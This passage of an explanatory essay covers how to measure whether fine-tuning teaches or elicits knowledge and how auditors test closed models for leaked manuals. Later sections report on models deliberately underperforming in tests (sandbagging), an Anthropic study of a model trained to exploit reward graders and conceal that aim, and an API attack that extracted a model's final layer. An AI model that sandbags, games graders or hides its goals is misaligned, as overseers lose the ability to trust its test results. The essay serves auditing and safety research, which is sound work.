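| 1,000 | 0.93 bits | 0.001 | 185 bits | 0.19 |

Both models would have the same scores before training and after 1,000 examples, but the slow one absorbed 200 times as much information.

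According to Donoway and colleagues, when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, the EDL per example tends to fall from the start, because a few examples are enough to show the model which ability to use. For instance, someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want the reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example settles which. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the EDL per example can rise before it falls. If a task involves 50 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, it still fails on many test questions.

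*Bits That Count* applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, in several model families. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a few bits from one example often brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers first taught a model to multiply using ordinary symbols. Fine-tuning it on a related task, which had previously required teaching, then behaved like elicitation and took 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. The models in these experiments had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

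### What the measure leaves out

EDL depends on how researchers train the model as well as on what the model knows. With a very low learning rate, a model could need 200 examples to show a skill it already had, and so look like the slow model in the table. A large EDL is therefore weaker evidence that training taught the model a skill than a small EDL is that training elicited one it already had. Researchers have to train models the same way to compare them.

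The calculation also counts only the answers, because Bob already has the questions. It therefore leaves out anything the model learns from the questions' wording. If a chemistry question explains a reaction in two paragraphs and then asks for a yes or no, the model might learn a lot of chemistry while the calculation counts one bit or less. An auditor who wants to rule out teaching should use short questions that contain no explanations.

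Learning the format of an answer can look like elicitation too. A model trained to reply "The answer is 7" learns the opening words within a few examples, and its score may jump because the grading program can now read its replies. Villuri and colleagues' largest model lost points when its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

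Rare knowledge hardly affects EDL, which is based on an average over the test questions. If a rule saves one bit on 1% of the questions, it improves the average by only 0.01 bits. An auditor worried about one dangerous procedure would need a test consisting of questions about that procedure.

A large EDL on a test of unrelated facts can't come from teaching in the usual sense, because learning some of the facts doesn't help with the others. A model that doesn't know people's birthdays gets no better at predicting the next one after studying 600, so the EDL stays near zero. If the EDL on such a test is clearly positive, and the model hasn't just learned a format or a way of guessing, the model must have held some of the facts already. This is Deeb and Roger's argument expressed in bits. On a multiplication test, the same positive EDL could come from teaching, because practice on some problems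 helps with others.

### How much could the training have memorised?

Another way to rule out that training taught a model the answers is to show that the trained part is too small to hold them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed such an argument in *Reasoning as State Transition* because the small classifier they trained on a model's activations could have memorised its training examples.

Suppose there are $N$ yes-or-no questions whose answers look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know them, so the answers contain $N$ bits. Suppose also that the trained part can store at most $P$ bits, and that the rest of the model knows nothing about the answers. Write $Y^N$ for the right answers and $\hat Y^N$ for the predictions. Everything the predictions reveal about the answers has to pass through the trained part, so

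$$I(Y^N;\hat Y^N)\le P\quad\Rightarrow\quad H(Y^N\mid\hat Y^N)\ge N-P$$

At least $N-P$ bits of uncertainty remain for someone who sees the predictions. How much uncertainty a given accuracy can leave depends on the binary entropy function,

$$h_2(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

which is 1 bit at an accuracy of 50% and zero at 100%. The remaining uncertainty can be at most $N\,h_2(1-\text{accuracy})$, where the accuracy is the average over all the questions. Putting the two limits together gives

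$$h_2(1-\text{accuracy})\ge 1-\frac{P}{N}$$

With $P=2{,}000$ and $N=10{,}000$, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.8, so training alone can produce an accuracy of at most 75.7%.

Something that can store only a fifth of the answers would score 60% if it memorised 2,000 of them and guessed the other 8,000. It could do better by dividing the questions into 2,000 groups of five and storing only whether YES or NO is more common in each group. Giving the more common answer to all five questions would be right 68.75% of the time on average. Better codes come closer to 76%, but none can exceed it.

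Now suppose the accuracy is 90%. The predictions must then contain at least 5,310 bits about the answers. If the trained part can hold only 2,000, the other 3,310 must have come from the original model.

The argument has two weak points apart from the value of $P$. It only bounds accuracy on the training questions, so it can't replace testing on unrelated facts, where training alone can't beat guessing. It also fails if the answers follow a simple rule. For example, a classifier needs very few bits to learn that statements containing "never" are usually false, and it could then answer 10,000 questions well.

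Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control as well. They trained the same classifier on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and on a copy with random weights, which knows nothing. These are four of their results, in per cent:

| Task | Always the commonest answer | Random weights | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives in which house, easiest, true or false | 50.0 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| Whether an answer to a maths problem is right | 50.0 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
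| Chains of logical statements, hardest, four options | 25.0 | 35.3 | 89.1 |
| Chains of logical statements, easiest, four options | 25.0 | 57.2 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier does no better than guessing without the model's knowledge, which is nearly true of the houses and the maths problems but not of the easiest logical chains. On those chains, the classifier with random weights got 57% right when guessing would give 25%, so it must have learned some regularity by itself. The pre-trained model still did far better, but its score of 100% should be compared with 57% rather than 25%.

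The same experiments give a reason not to treat every gain from training as either stored answers or new ones. On the hardest true-or-false questions about houses, post-training raised the accuracy of the models' written answers by up to 30 points, but it raised the classifier's accuracy before the model had written anything by only 2. In models trained to reason, the classifier's accuracy rose as the model worked through a puzzle. Post-training had apparently taught these models to work out answers that weren't in their activations at the start. (Some of the 30 points may also come from format, since base models are less reliable at putting an answer where a grading program looks for it.)

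### Why nobody knows the value of P

For a real model, $P$ is hard to determine. A linear classifier that reads 4,000 activations has about 4,000 weights. At 16 bits each, $P$ could be as high as 64,000, and the bound wouldn't limit accuracy on 10,000 questions. But training can't set every stored bit to a useful value. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits. By memorising alone, the classifier could reach 96.9% accuracy at 2 bits per weight, but only 61.7% at 0.1 bits per weight.

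The lower figures have an empirical basis in work by Donoway and colleagues, who measured how many bits each parameter of a small trainable add-on could absorb before the add-on did worse than training the whole model. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. They consider the reason for these values an open question. An auditor can't use the values as $P$, because they describe what training usually achieves and the bound requires a maximum. The values also depend on whether the training elicits or teaches, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

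The storage size of the trained parameters is the only safe maximum for how much fine-tuning can add, so the practical solution is to train very few of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits. With that much storage, memorising 10,000 coin-flip answers could reach at most 82% accuracy, and anything higher would have to come from the pre-trained model.

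The small number of bits is less conclusive for a skill. A text of 3,200 bits is about 400 ordinary characters long, which is far too short to hold 10,000 unrelated answers but long enough to state a simple rule.

### Compressing what the training wrote

Instead of limiting the trained part beforehand, researchers can train a larger one and then see how far they can shrink it. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, did this with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original model unchanged and puts everything it learns into a separate file called an adapter. They compressed each adapter by different amounts, loaded it back into the model, and measured how much of the improvement survived:

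$$\text{Retain}(r)=\frac{L_0-L_r}{L_0-L_{\text{raw}}}\qquad\qquad R^*=\min\{r:\text{Retain}(r)\ge 0.9\}$$

$L_0$ is the original model's average surprisal on test examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ is its surprisal with the full adapter, and $L_r$ is its surprisal with an adapter compressed to $r$ bits per stored number. If the surprisal falls from 2.0 to 1.0 with the full adapter and to 1.08 with the compressed one, the compressed adapter retains 92% of the gain. The behavioural rate, $R^*$, is the smallest size that retains at least 90% of the gain.

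Adapters turned out to be very compressible. One adapter raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 61.5 points. Compressed to about 2 bits per number, it kept 98.6% of this gain, and at about 1 bit it kept 85.7%. Another compression method, also at about 1 bit, reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately but kept only 3% of the gain, because it deleted small but important rows. $R^*$ is therefore the smallest size that a particular compression method achieved, and a better method might achieve a smaller one.

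The adapter's size is also a very loose upper limit on what the model learned. At 0.41 bits per number, one of the lower rates in the study, an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B still takes up about 2 megabytes, or 17 million bits. That value of $P$ would be useless with any ordinary set of questions.

One of David and colleagues' experiments bears on whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or adds it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with correct final answers but worked explanations taken from other problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the adapter heavily, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than the original model's and almost equal to the 83.2% it reached after training on the correct explanations. The mismatched explanations can hardly have taught the model to solve these problems. Most of the gain from training on the correct explanations therefore probably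 also came from eliciting ability the model already had, although the correct final answers could have taught it something.

### Why a figure in bits needs a dataset and a model

To test whether any of these measurements recovers a known amount of information, David and colleagues made datasets that each contained a known number of bits. A model had to learn which of 16 labels went with each of 128 items. A random choice among 16 labels contains 4 bits, so a dataset contained 4 bits of new information if a single random choice determined all the labels, and 512 if every item had its own random label. Other versions contained 64, 128 and 256 bits.

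A prequential estimate ranked the five datasets correctly by size, and its values were between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true sizes. The code used for this estimate could return to the untrained model's predictions whenever those gave a shorter message. With errors in that range, the estimate for a 64-bit dataset would fall between 70 and 224 bits. That is precise enough to tell 4 bits from 512, but not always 64 from 128. $R^*$ did not follow the order of the sizes, so how much room an adapter needs is a poor guide to how much new information its training data contained.

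$R^*$ also changed with the model. David and colleagues trained seven base models on the same three datasets. For six of them, the adapter for labelling items in financial reports was the most compressible, but for Qwen2.5-7B it was the one for maths. The maths adapter needed 0.41 bits per number on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra training in mathematics. $R^*$ measures the space needed to keep 90% of whatever the model gained, so a model that knows more maths does not necessarily need less. Its gain may be smaller but come from corrections that are harder to compress.

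EDL depends on the model for a simpler reason, since surprisal is always calculated from a particular model's predictions. In the table, the same 1,000 examples gave the quick model less than 1 bit and the slow one 185 bits. The number of bits a dataset teaches is therefore defined only for a given model, just as the V-information in a text is defined only for a given observer. Any such figure should also name the training method and, for $R^*$, the compression method.

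David and colleagues tried to predict $R^*$ using only the data and the untrained model. One statistic, based on the corrections that each example would make to the model, ranked 24 training sets well on Mistral-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and moderately well on Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.59. But its correlation was −0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, and a related statistic reached only −0.4 on Qwen3-8B. Predictions that work on one or two open models may therefore fail on another, and outsiders cannot check them on a closed model because they have no access to an adapter file.

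## What an audit of a closed model can establish

Suppose a pump manufacturer fears that its confidential maintenance manuals have leaked into the training data of a closed model. The company writes 200 questions with short answers, such as the tightening torque of a particular valve, and keeps them private. An auditor asks the model each question once, in a new conversation, and the model gets none right.

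### What a score of zero means

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly under the auditor's settings. The chance of getting every question wrong is then

$$P(\text{none right})=\prod_{i=1}^{200}(1-p_i)\le e^{-\sum_i p_i}$$

If the model averaged three or more right answers per run of 200, it would score zero in less than 5% of runs. After a score of zero, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average is below three in 200, or 1.5%. This is the $3/n$ bound with $n = 200$.

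That limit applies to the average, not to each question. If the model had a 45% chance of answering each of five questions correctly and no chance on the others, it would still score zero in about one run in 20. Asking every question ten times would almost certainly reveal those five.

The manufacturer probably cares more about whether the model has stored the manuals' contents. Let $s$ be the share of the answers that the model has stored and $r$ the share of stored answers that a plain question brings out. The model should then get about $s\times r$ of the questions right, so

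$$s\le\frac{0.015}{r}$$

Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 74% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded. If $r$ is that high for the audited model, its score of zero means it could have stored at most 2% of the answers, or four of them. Gemma 3 1B recalled only 6%, and with that value of $r$ the limit rises to 25%, or 50 answers. Nobody has measured $r$ for leaked manuals, which probably appear far less often in training data than Wikipedia does. If $r$ is below 1.5%, the score of zero sets no limit on what the model has stored.

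The auditor should also read the replies. Two hundred wrong torque values suggest that the model was guessing, but 200 refusals are almost no evidence of what it knows. A grading program might also have rejected correct answers because of their units. Adding 20 questions from the manufacturer's public brochures would help catch such problems. If the model fails those too, the auditor should check the test before drawing any conclusion about the manuals.

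A multiple-choice version of the 200 questions would test whether the model recognises the answers. With four options per question, a model that guesses gets 50 right on average, and it gets 61 or more right less than 5% of the time. Suppose this model gets 80 right. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then $0.25+0.75k=0.4$, so it recognises about 20% of the answers even though it produced none of them in the open-ended test. If an open-weight model trained before the manuals existed also gets 80 right, the correct options can probably be identified without knowledge of the manuals.

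| Claim | Does 0 of 200 support it? | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gives these answers when asked this way | Yes, with an average below 1.5% | More runs |
| Users can't get the answers from the model | No | Other wordings, reasoning, multiple choice |
| The model hasn't stored the answers | No | Access to the weights, or fine-tuning on half of the questions |
| The manuals weren't in the training data | No | The provider's records of its training data |
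| The model is withholding the answers | No | Evidence that it recognises them |
| The next version will also fail | No | Repeating the test |

An auditor can learn more from one right answer than from 200 wrong ones. If the model gives a five-digit part number that appears only in the manuals, it has almost certainly had access to their contents, through its training data or a web search. Michaelov and colleagues accept evidence from closed models for this kind of claim, which they call an existence proof, because it requires only that the system did something once. They think general claims about a closed model's behavior are possible only in principle, because the provider can change the model without notice.

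### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. The auditor decides beforehand how often the test may overturn a true presumption.

What the law presumes matters a great deal when the model scores zero. If the law presumes that the model can't state the manufacturer's answers, a zero doesn't overturn the presumption, but a weak test could produce the same result. A model that answers 1% of such questions correctly would score zero on 200 of them 13% of the time. If the law instead presumes that the model can state at least 5% of the answers, the provider can use the zero to overturn the presumption, because such a model would get all 200 wrong only about once in 28,000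 runs. Both presumptions are about what the model can state. To test what it has stored, both sides would first have to agree on a value for $r$.

The manufacturer's report could then say:

> On 5 October 2026, the auditor asked the named version of the model 200 questions, once each, in new conversations with reasoning on and web search off. The model gave 171 wrong answers, 29 refusals and no right answers. If the test were repeated many times under the same conditions, the model would average fewer than three right answers per test (95% confidence). The test did not measure whether the model recognises the answers, gives them in response to other prompts, or has stored them.

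### Filling in surprising words

An auditor with text-only access can also test whether the model has memorised the wording of a document. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) remove one surprising word at a time from a passage and ask the model to fill the gap. They call these questions information-guided probes. If the rest of the passage gives little clue to the word, a correct answer suggests that the model has seen the text.

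To find such words, they used BERT, an older model with only 110 million parameters, which is less likely to have memorised the text. They chose words that BERT gave a low probability or ranked below many alternatives. The two measures can disagree. If BERT gives one candidate nearly all the probability, the second candidate has a low probability but only one serious rival, so a model could guess it fairly easily. In some tests, they also asked small chat models to fill in the gaps and discarded any word that these models guessed correctly.

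Ravichander and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the questions and compared it with the original. When the gaps were low-probability words, the original filled 17% correctly and the fine-tuned version 90%. After they used the small chat models to remove easy words, the scores were 6.6% and 84.8% on 258 gaps. An earlier method, in which ChatGPT chose the words, gave scores of 38.8% and 88.8%. The difference was smaller because the original model could guess so many of the words.

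This experiment measured memory of the questions, not knowledge of the answers. A model could memorise all 200 of the manufacturer's questions from a leaked file without the answer key, or learn every answer from the manuals without seeing a question. To test whether the model had memorised the manuals, the auditor would have to remove words from them and ask the model to fill them in, which means sending confidential text to a provider that may keep it.

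Narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces, so the difference would probably be smaller in a real audit. There is also no otherwise identical model, trained without the passages, to compare a closed model with. Instead, the manufacturer could write new passages in the same style after the model's release and compare how many blanks the model fills in the old and new passages. If the model filled 18 of 258 blanks in the new passages, it would have to fill about 32 in the old ones before the difference was unlikely to be chance.

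The results were weaker for real documents. Ravichander and colleagues gave GPT-4 excerpts from popular books, which they assumed it had memorised, and from books published after its training. When the missing words were characters' names, the method flagged 75% of the popular excerpts, and 82% of the excerpts it flagged were from popular books. The 82% figure depends on the makeup of the sample, about half of which came from popular books. If a model had memorised only one document in 20, about four out of five flags would be wrong at the same error rates. A popular book is also much easier to detect than a pump manual.

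Asking a model to fill in missing words can reveal memorised text that it no longer reproduces at length. The *New York Times* alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models continued its articles almost word for word. By May 2024 they no longer did, perhaps because of new training or filters. Ravichander and colleagues gave GPT-4 the openings of 100 of these articles and of 100 later CNN articles. Comparing its continuations with the originals distinguished the two groups no better than chance. When they tested it with missing words instead, 65% of the articles flagged as memorised came from the *Times*. On GPT-3.5, though, the missing-word test did worse than comparing continuations.

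Token probabilities would make accusations more reliable. On the books test with Llama-2-70B, the best probability method was correct on 99.5% of the excerpts it flagged, compared with 76% for the missing-names method. However, it found only 10% of the popular excerpts, while the missing-names method found 30%. Ravichander and colleagues recommend probability methods where available, but different methods found different passages, so an auditor may want to use more than one.

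### Open models as stand-ins

Another way to work around missing access is to study an open-weight model and assume that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each paired with a passage.

For each question they calculated the margin $m$ between the two answers. Then they deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change:

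$$\Delta m_i=m(\text{whole prompt})-m(\text{prompt without sentence }i)$$

The changes show which sentences the model's answer depends on. For every pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's figures that a linear fit to the other model's figures explains.

The median $r^2$ between models was 0.718 for the margins and 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence. Between open and closed models, it was 0.669 and 0.404. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168. Two models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, so an auditor who has checked only that their answers match can't assume that an explanation of one model's answer also applies to the other.

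Even the agreement on margins partly reflected agreement about which answer was right. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median agreement fell to 0.498, and it fell to 0.407 for questions whose correct answer was "no". A stand-in that gets the same questions right as a closed model may still be a poor guide to how uncertain the closed model is.

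Stand-ins worked better for some questions than for others. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, was tested on identifying the passage sentence that affected GPT-4o most. It succeeded 82% of the time on the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other two-thirds, it succeeded only 47% of the time. An auditor can find the favourable questions using the open model alone, but Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to find them.

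Similarity between two models' internals can also be misleading. Open models agreed closely on attention, a measure of which parts of the text a network draws on, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how deleting each sentence affected another model's answer. Deleting sentences was a better guide than attention to what a closed model's answer depended on, and it requires only token probabilities, not the model's weights.

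None of this shows that two models have stored the same facts. BoolQ's passages supply the information, but the pump questions depend on memory, and two developers may have collected different manuals. An auditor also needs token probabilities from the closed model to check the match, and Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these probabilities were unavailable. Repeated sampling could in principle replace them, but taking 100 samples for each of the 27,516 shortened BoolQ prompts would require about 2.75 million requests.

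### Comparing a closed model with a calibration curve

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses open models to estimate how much a closed model knows overall. The test began with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. Few of the answers can be deduced, so a model has to store them, and larger models have more room. After removing 89 questions with faulty or ambiguous answers, Li plotted the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

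$$A=\alpha\log_{10}N+\beta\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat N=10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

$A$ is the average score across the seven levels and $N$ is the number of parameters. With a slope $\alpha$ of 0.159, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

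Li checked the line by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, that interval is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The line doesn't seem to go out of date quickly, because among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored barely higher than older ones of the same size.

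The factor of 3.2 comes from open models, and Li can't check it on closed ones because developers don't publish those models' sizes. Only two of the sizes used to fit the line reach a trillion parameters (about 1 and 1.6 trillion), so the figure for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation. An earlier version of the study subtracted points for wrong answers. Two outside readers found that the scoring code differed from the description and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty. Li dropped the penalty and reports that changing it can move individual estimates by a factor of two or three.

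Refusals can cause a much larger error, because a refusal scores the same as ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth level of difficulty, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. If the two models knew the same facts, refusing more often would have reduced the size estimate by a factor of $10^{0.215/0.159}$, or about 22, far outside the stated interval. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower limits. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the refused questions Sonnet 4 could have answered, so the size of the error is unknown.

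A calibration curve might reveal that a score of zero is suspiciously low, though it can't show whether a model has learned one particular manual. Suppose that open models with similar general scores answer 5% of the pump questions correctly. A closed model that did equally well would almost never get zero right out of 200, so an auditor who sees that score should look for refusals, a filter or withheld knowledge. The closed model's developer might also have collected less text about pumps.

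An audit result for one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if their names are nearly identical. In Li's data, when two unrelated models get the same obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests shared weights. The figure was under 10% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and between later versions up to 5.4. That fits separately trained models, though each comparison had only 11 to 48 questions.

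### When a failed attempt limits the risk

Regulators often want an upper limit on what a model could reveal to someone who tried hard. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator would have to show to establish such a limit. The post is mainly about dangerous skills, but much of its argument also applies to stored information.

If auditors fail to elicit some knowledge from a model, that is reassuring only if they were at least as skilled and persistent as the users they stand in for. A large professional team might stand in for a lone criminal, but one auditor with 200 questions can't stand in for thousands of customers. The evaluator also has to repeat the test as prompting methods improve. Repeating it helps only while the provider controls the model, because nobody can withdraw weights that have been published or stolen.

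A model may do worse in a test than it would elsewhere. It might refuse, imitate an ordinary person's limited knowledge, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). One remedy is to question a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. The evaluator must then argue that this training would have removed any underperformance, or that remaining underperformance is unlikely.

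The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on half of the questions and test it on the rest. Redwood Research identifies three conditions for this to work:

- If the model holds back on the test questions, it also holds back on the training questions.
- Training penalises holding back.
- The penalty is enough to remove the behaviour.

With the pump questions, the second condition is easy to meet because the manufacturer has the right answers. It is harder to meet with skills, since human teachers may be unable to demonstrate the best a model can do. The first condition could fail if the model holds back only on questions about one dangerous pump and all of those questions are in the test half. The third could fail if the model holds back so rarely that this hardly affects its training score. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, a model could also avoid ever producing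 the answers that training would reward.

Evaluators can rehearse the procedure on models built to underperform, such as the password-locked ones. But as the post points out, a model that learned to underperform in some other way might respond differently. An outsider with text-only access usually has neither a helpful-only version nor the ability to fine-tune, so a result of 0 of 200 isn't an upper limit on what someone with more access could extract.

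### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors can't try every possible prompt, so they test the ones they happen to think of. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who learns what the test contains can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, auditors could search systematically for prompts that cause failures, study the activations, and fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

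Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least text-only access. They point out that the same training data or training method can produce models that behave quite differently, so only tests of the finished model show what it does. Querying the model is cheap, exposes few trade secrets, and works the same way after the developer changes the design. They compare text-only access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect the car's parts as well.

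Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that auditors may need token probabilities or related open models in addition to text access, and Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. For the pump audit, queries are the right way to find out what customers receive, but a poor way to find out what the model has stored.

An audit's results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor and the public use the same system, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say the match is guaranteed. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. A provider could also recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending some questions through ordinary customer accounts.

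In 2025, researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic compared teams with different access to the same model. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and didn't find it. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had limited access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered more.

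### Why providers withhold probabilities

Token probabilities can help a competitor copy part of a model. As Chlenski and colleagues explain, a model calculates each token's logit by multiplying its final activations by a fixed list of numbers for that token:

$$\text{logit}_t=z\cdot u_t$$

Here $z$ contains $d$ activations, and $u_t$ is the list for token $t$. A model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand activations in $z$, so its logits can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Anyone who collects logits from more than $d$ prompts can work out $d$, which providers usually keep secret. With enough data, they can also recover the lists $u_t$, apart from the choice of coordinates.

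In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and others extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the probability of chosen tokens, so the researchers could bring any token into the list. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The method recovers only the final layer, which is far from a working copy of the model.

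An auditor needs much less information than this attack does. To find $d$ for a model with 2,048 final activations, an attacker needs at least 2,049 prompts and 2,049 tokens for each, or about 4.2 million numbers. The provider could instead let a vetted auditor submit whole answers and return one total logprob for each. For the pump audit, the manufacturer could submit the right answer and 19 plausible wrong ones for each question, and receive 4,000 numbers. If the provider capped requests, it would reveal very little.

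The manufacturer would learn much more from these scores than it did from 200 wrong answers. If the model knew nothing about the manuals, the right answer should have the highest score on about ten of the 200 questions, with less than a 5% chance of this happening on 16 or more. This assumes that the wrong answers are equally plausible to somebody who hasn't read the manuals, which the auditor could again check with an older open model. If the model always reasons before it answers, the provider would also have to say whether the scores include that reasoning.

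Casper and colleagues propose a broader compromise called de facto white-box access. Auditors could run any analysis, including fine-tuning, on the provider's computers, but couldn't copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms and legal agreements like those auditors use in other industries. With de facto white-box access, the manufacturer could fine-tune the model on 100 of its questions and test it on the other 100.

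### What the law gives auditors

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, but doesn't give that right to others who want to run an audit. The Commission may evaluate a model to check legal compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through the API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts. The article doesn't name weights or token probabilities, so it leaves open whether "other technical means" covers them. The pump manufacturer could complain to the Commission but couldn't request access under Article 92.

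The EU's AI Act also provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems before they go on sale. The provider carries out some of these and an outside body carries out others, as Cen and Alur describe. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and gives some researchers special access to their data. It would cover a language model only if the model were part of such a service. Data protection authorities have broad powers to test whether companies comply with EU privacy law. Those powers would be more useful to a patient whose medical history has leaked than to a pump manufacturer.

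A legal right to audit a model doesn't necessarily include the right to query it. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but auditors must normally use records of past decisions. They may use invented test cases only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An audit of past decisions could show how a tool has treated applicants, but not what information its underlying model has stored.

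Without a legal right to access, auditors depend on what providers offer. Casper and colleagues report that, as of the start of 2024, publicly known voluntary outside audits had relied on queries and limited documentation. They ask auditors to state their access and methods. With that information, readers of the pump audit would know that the zero came from written answers alone.
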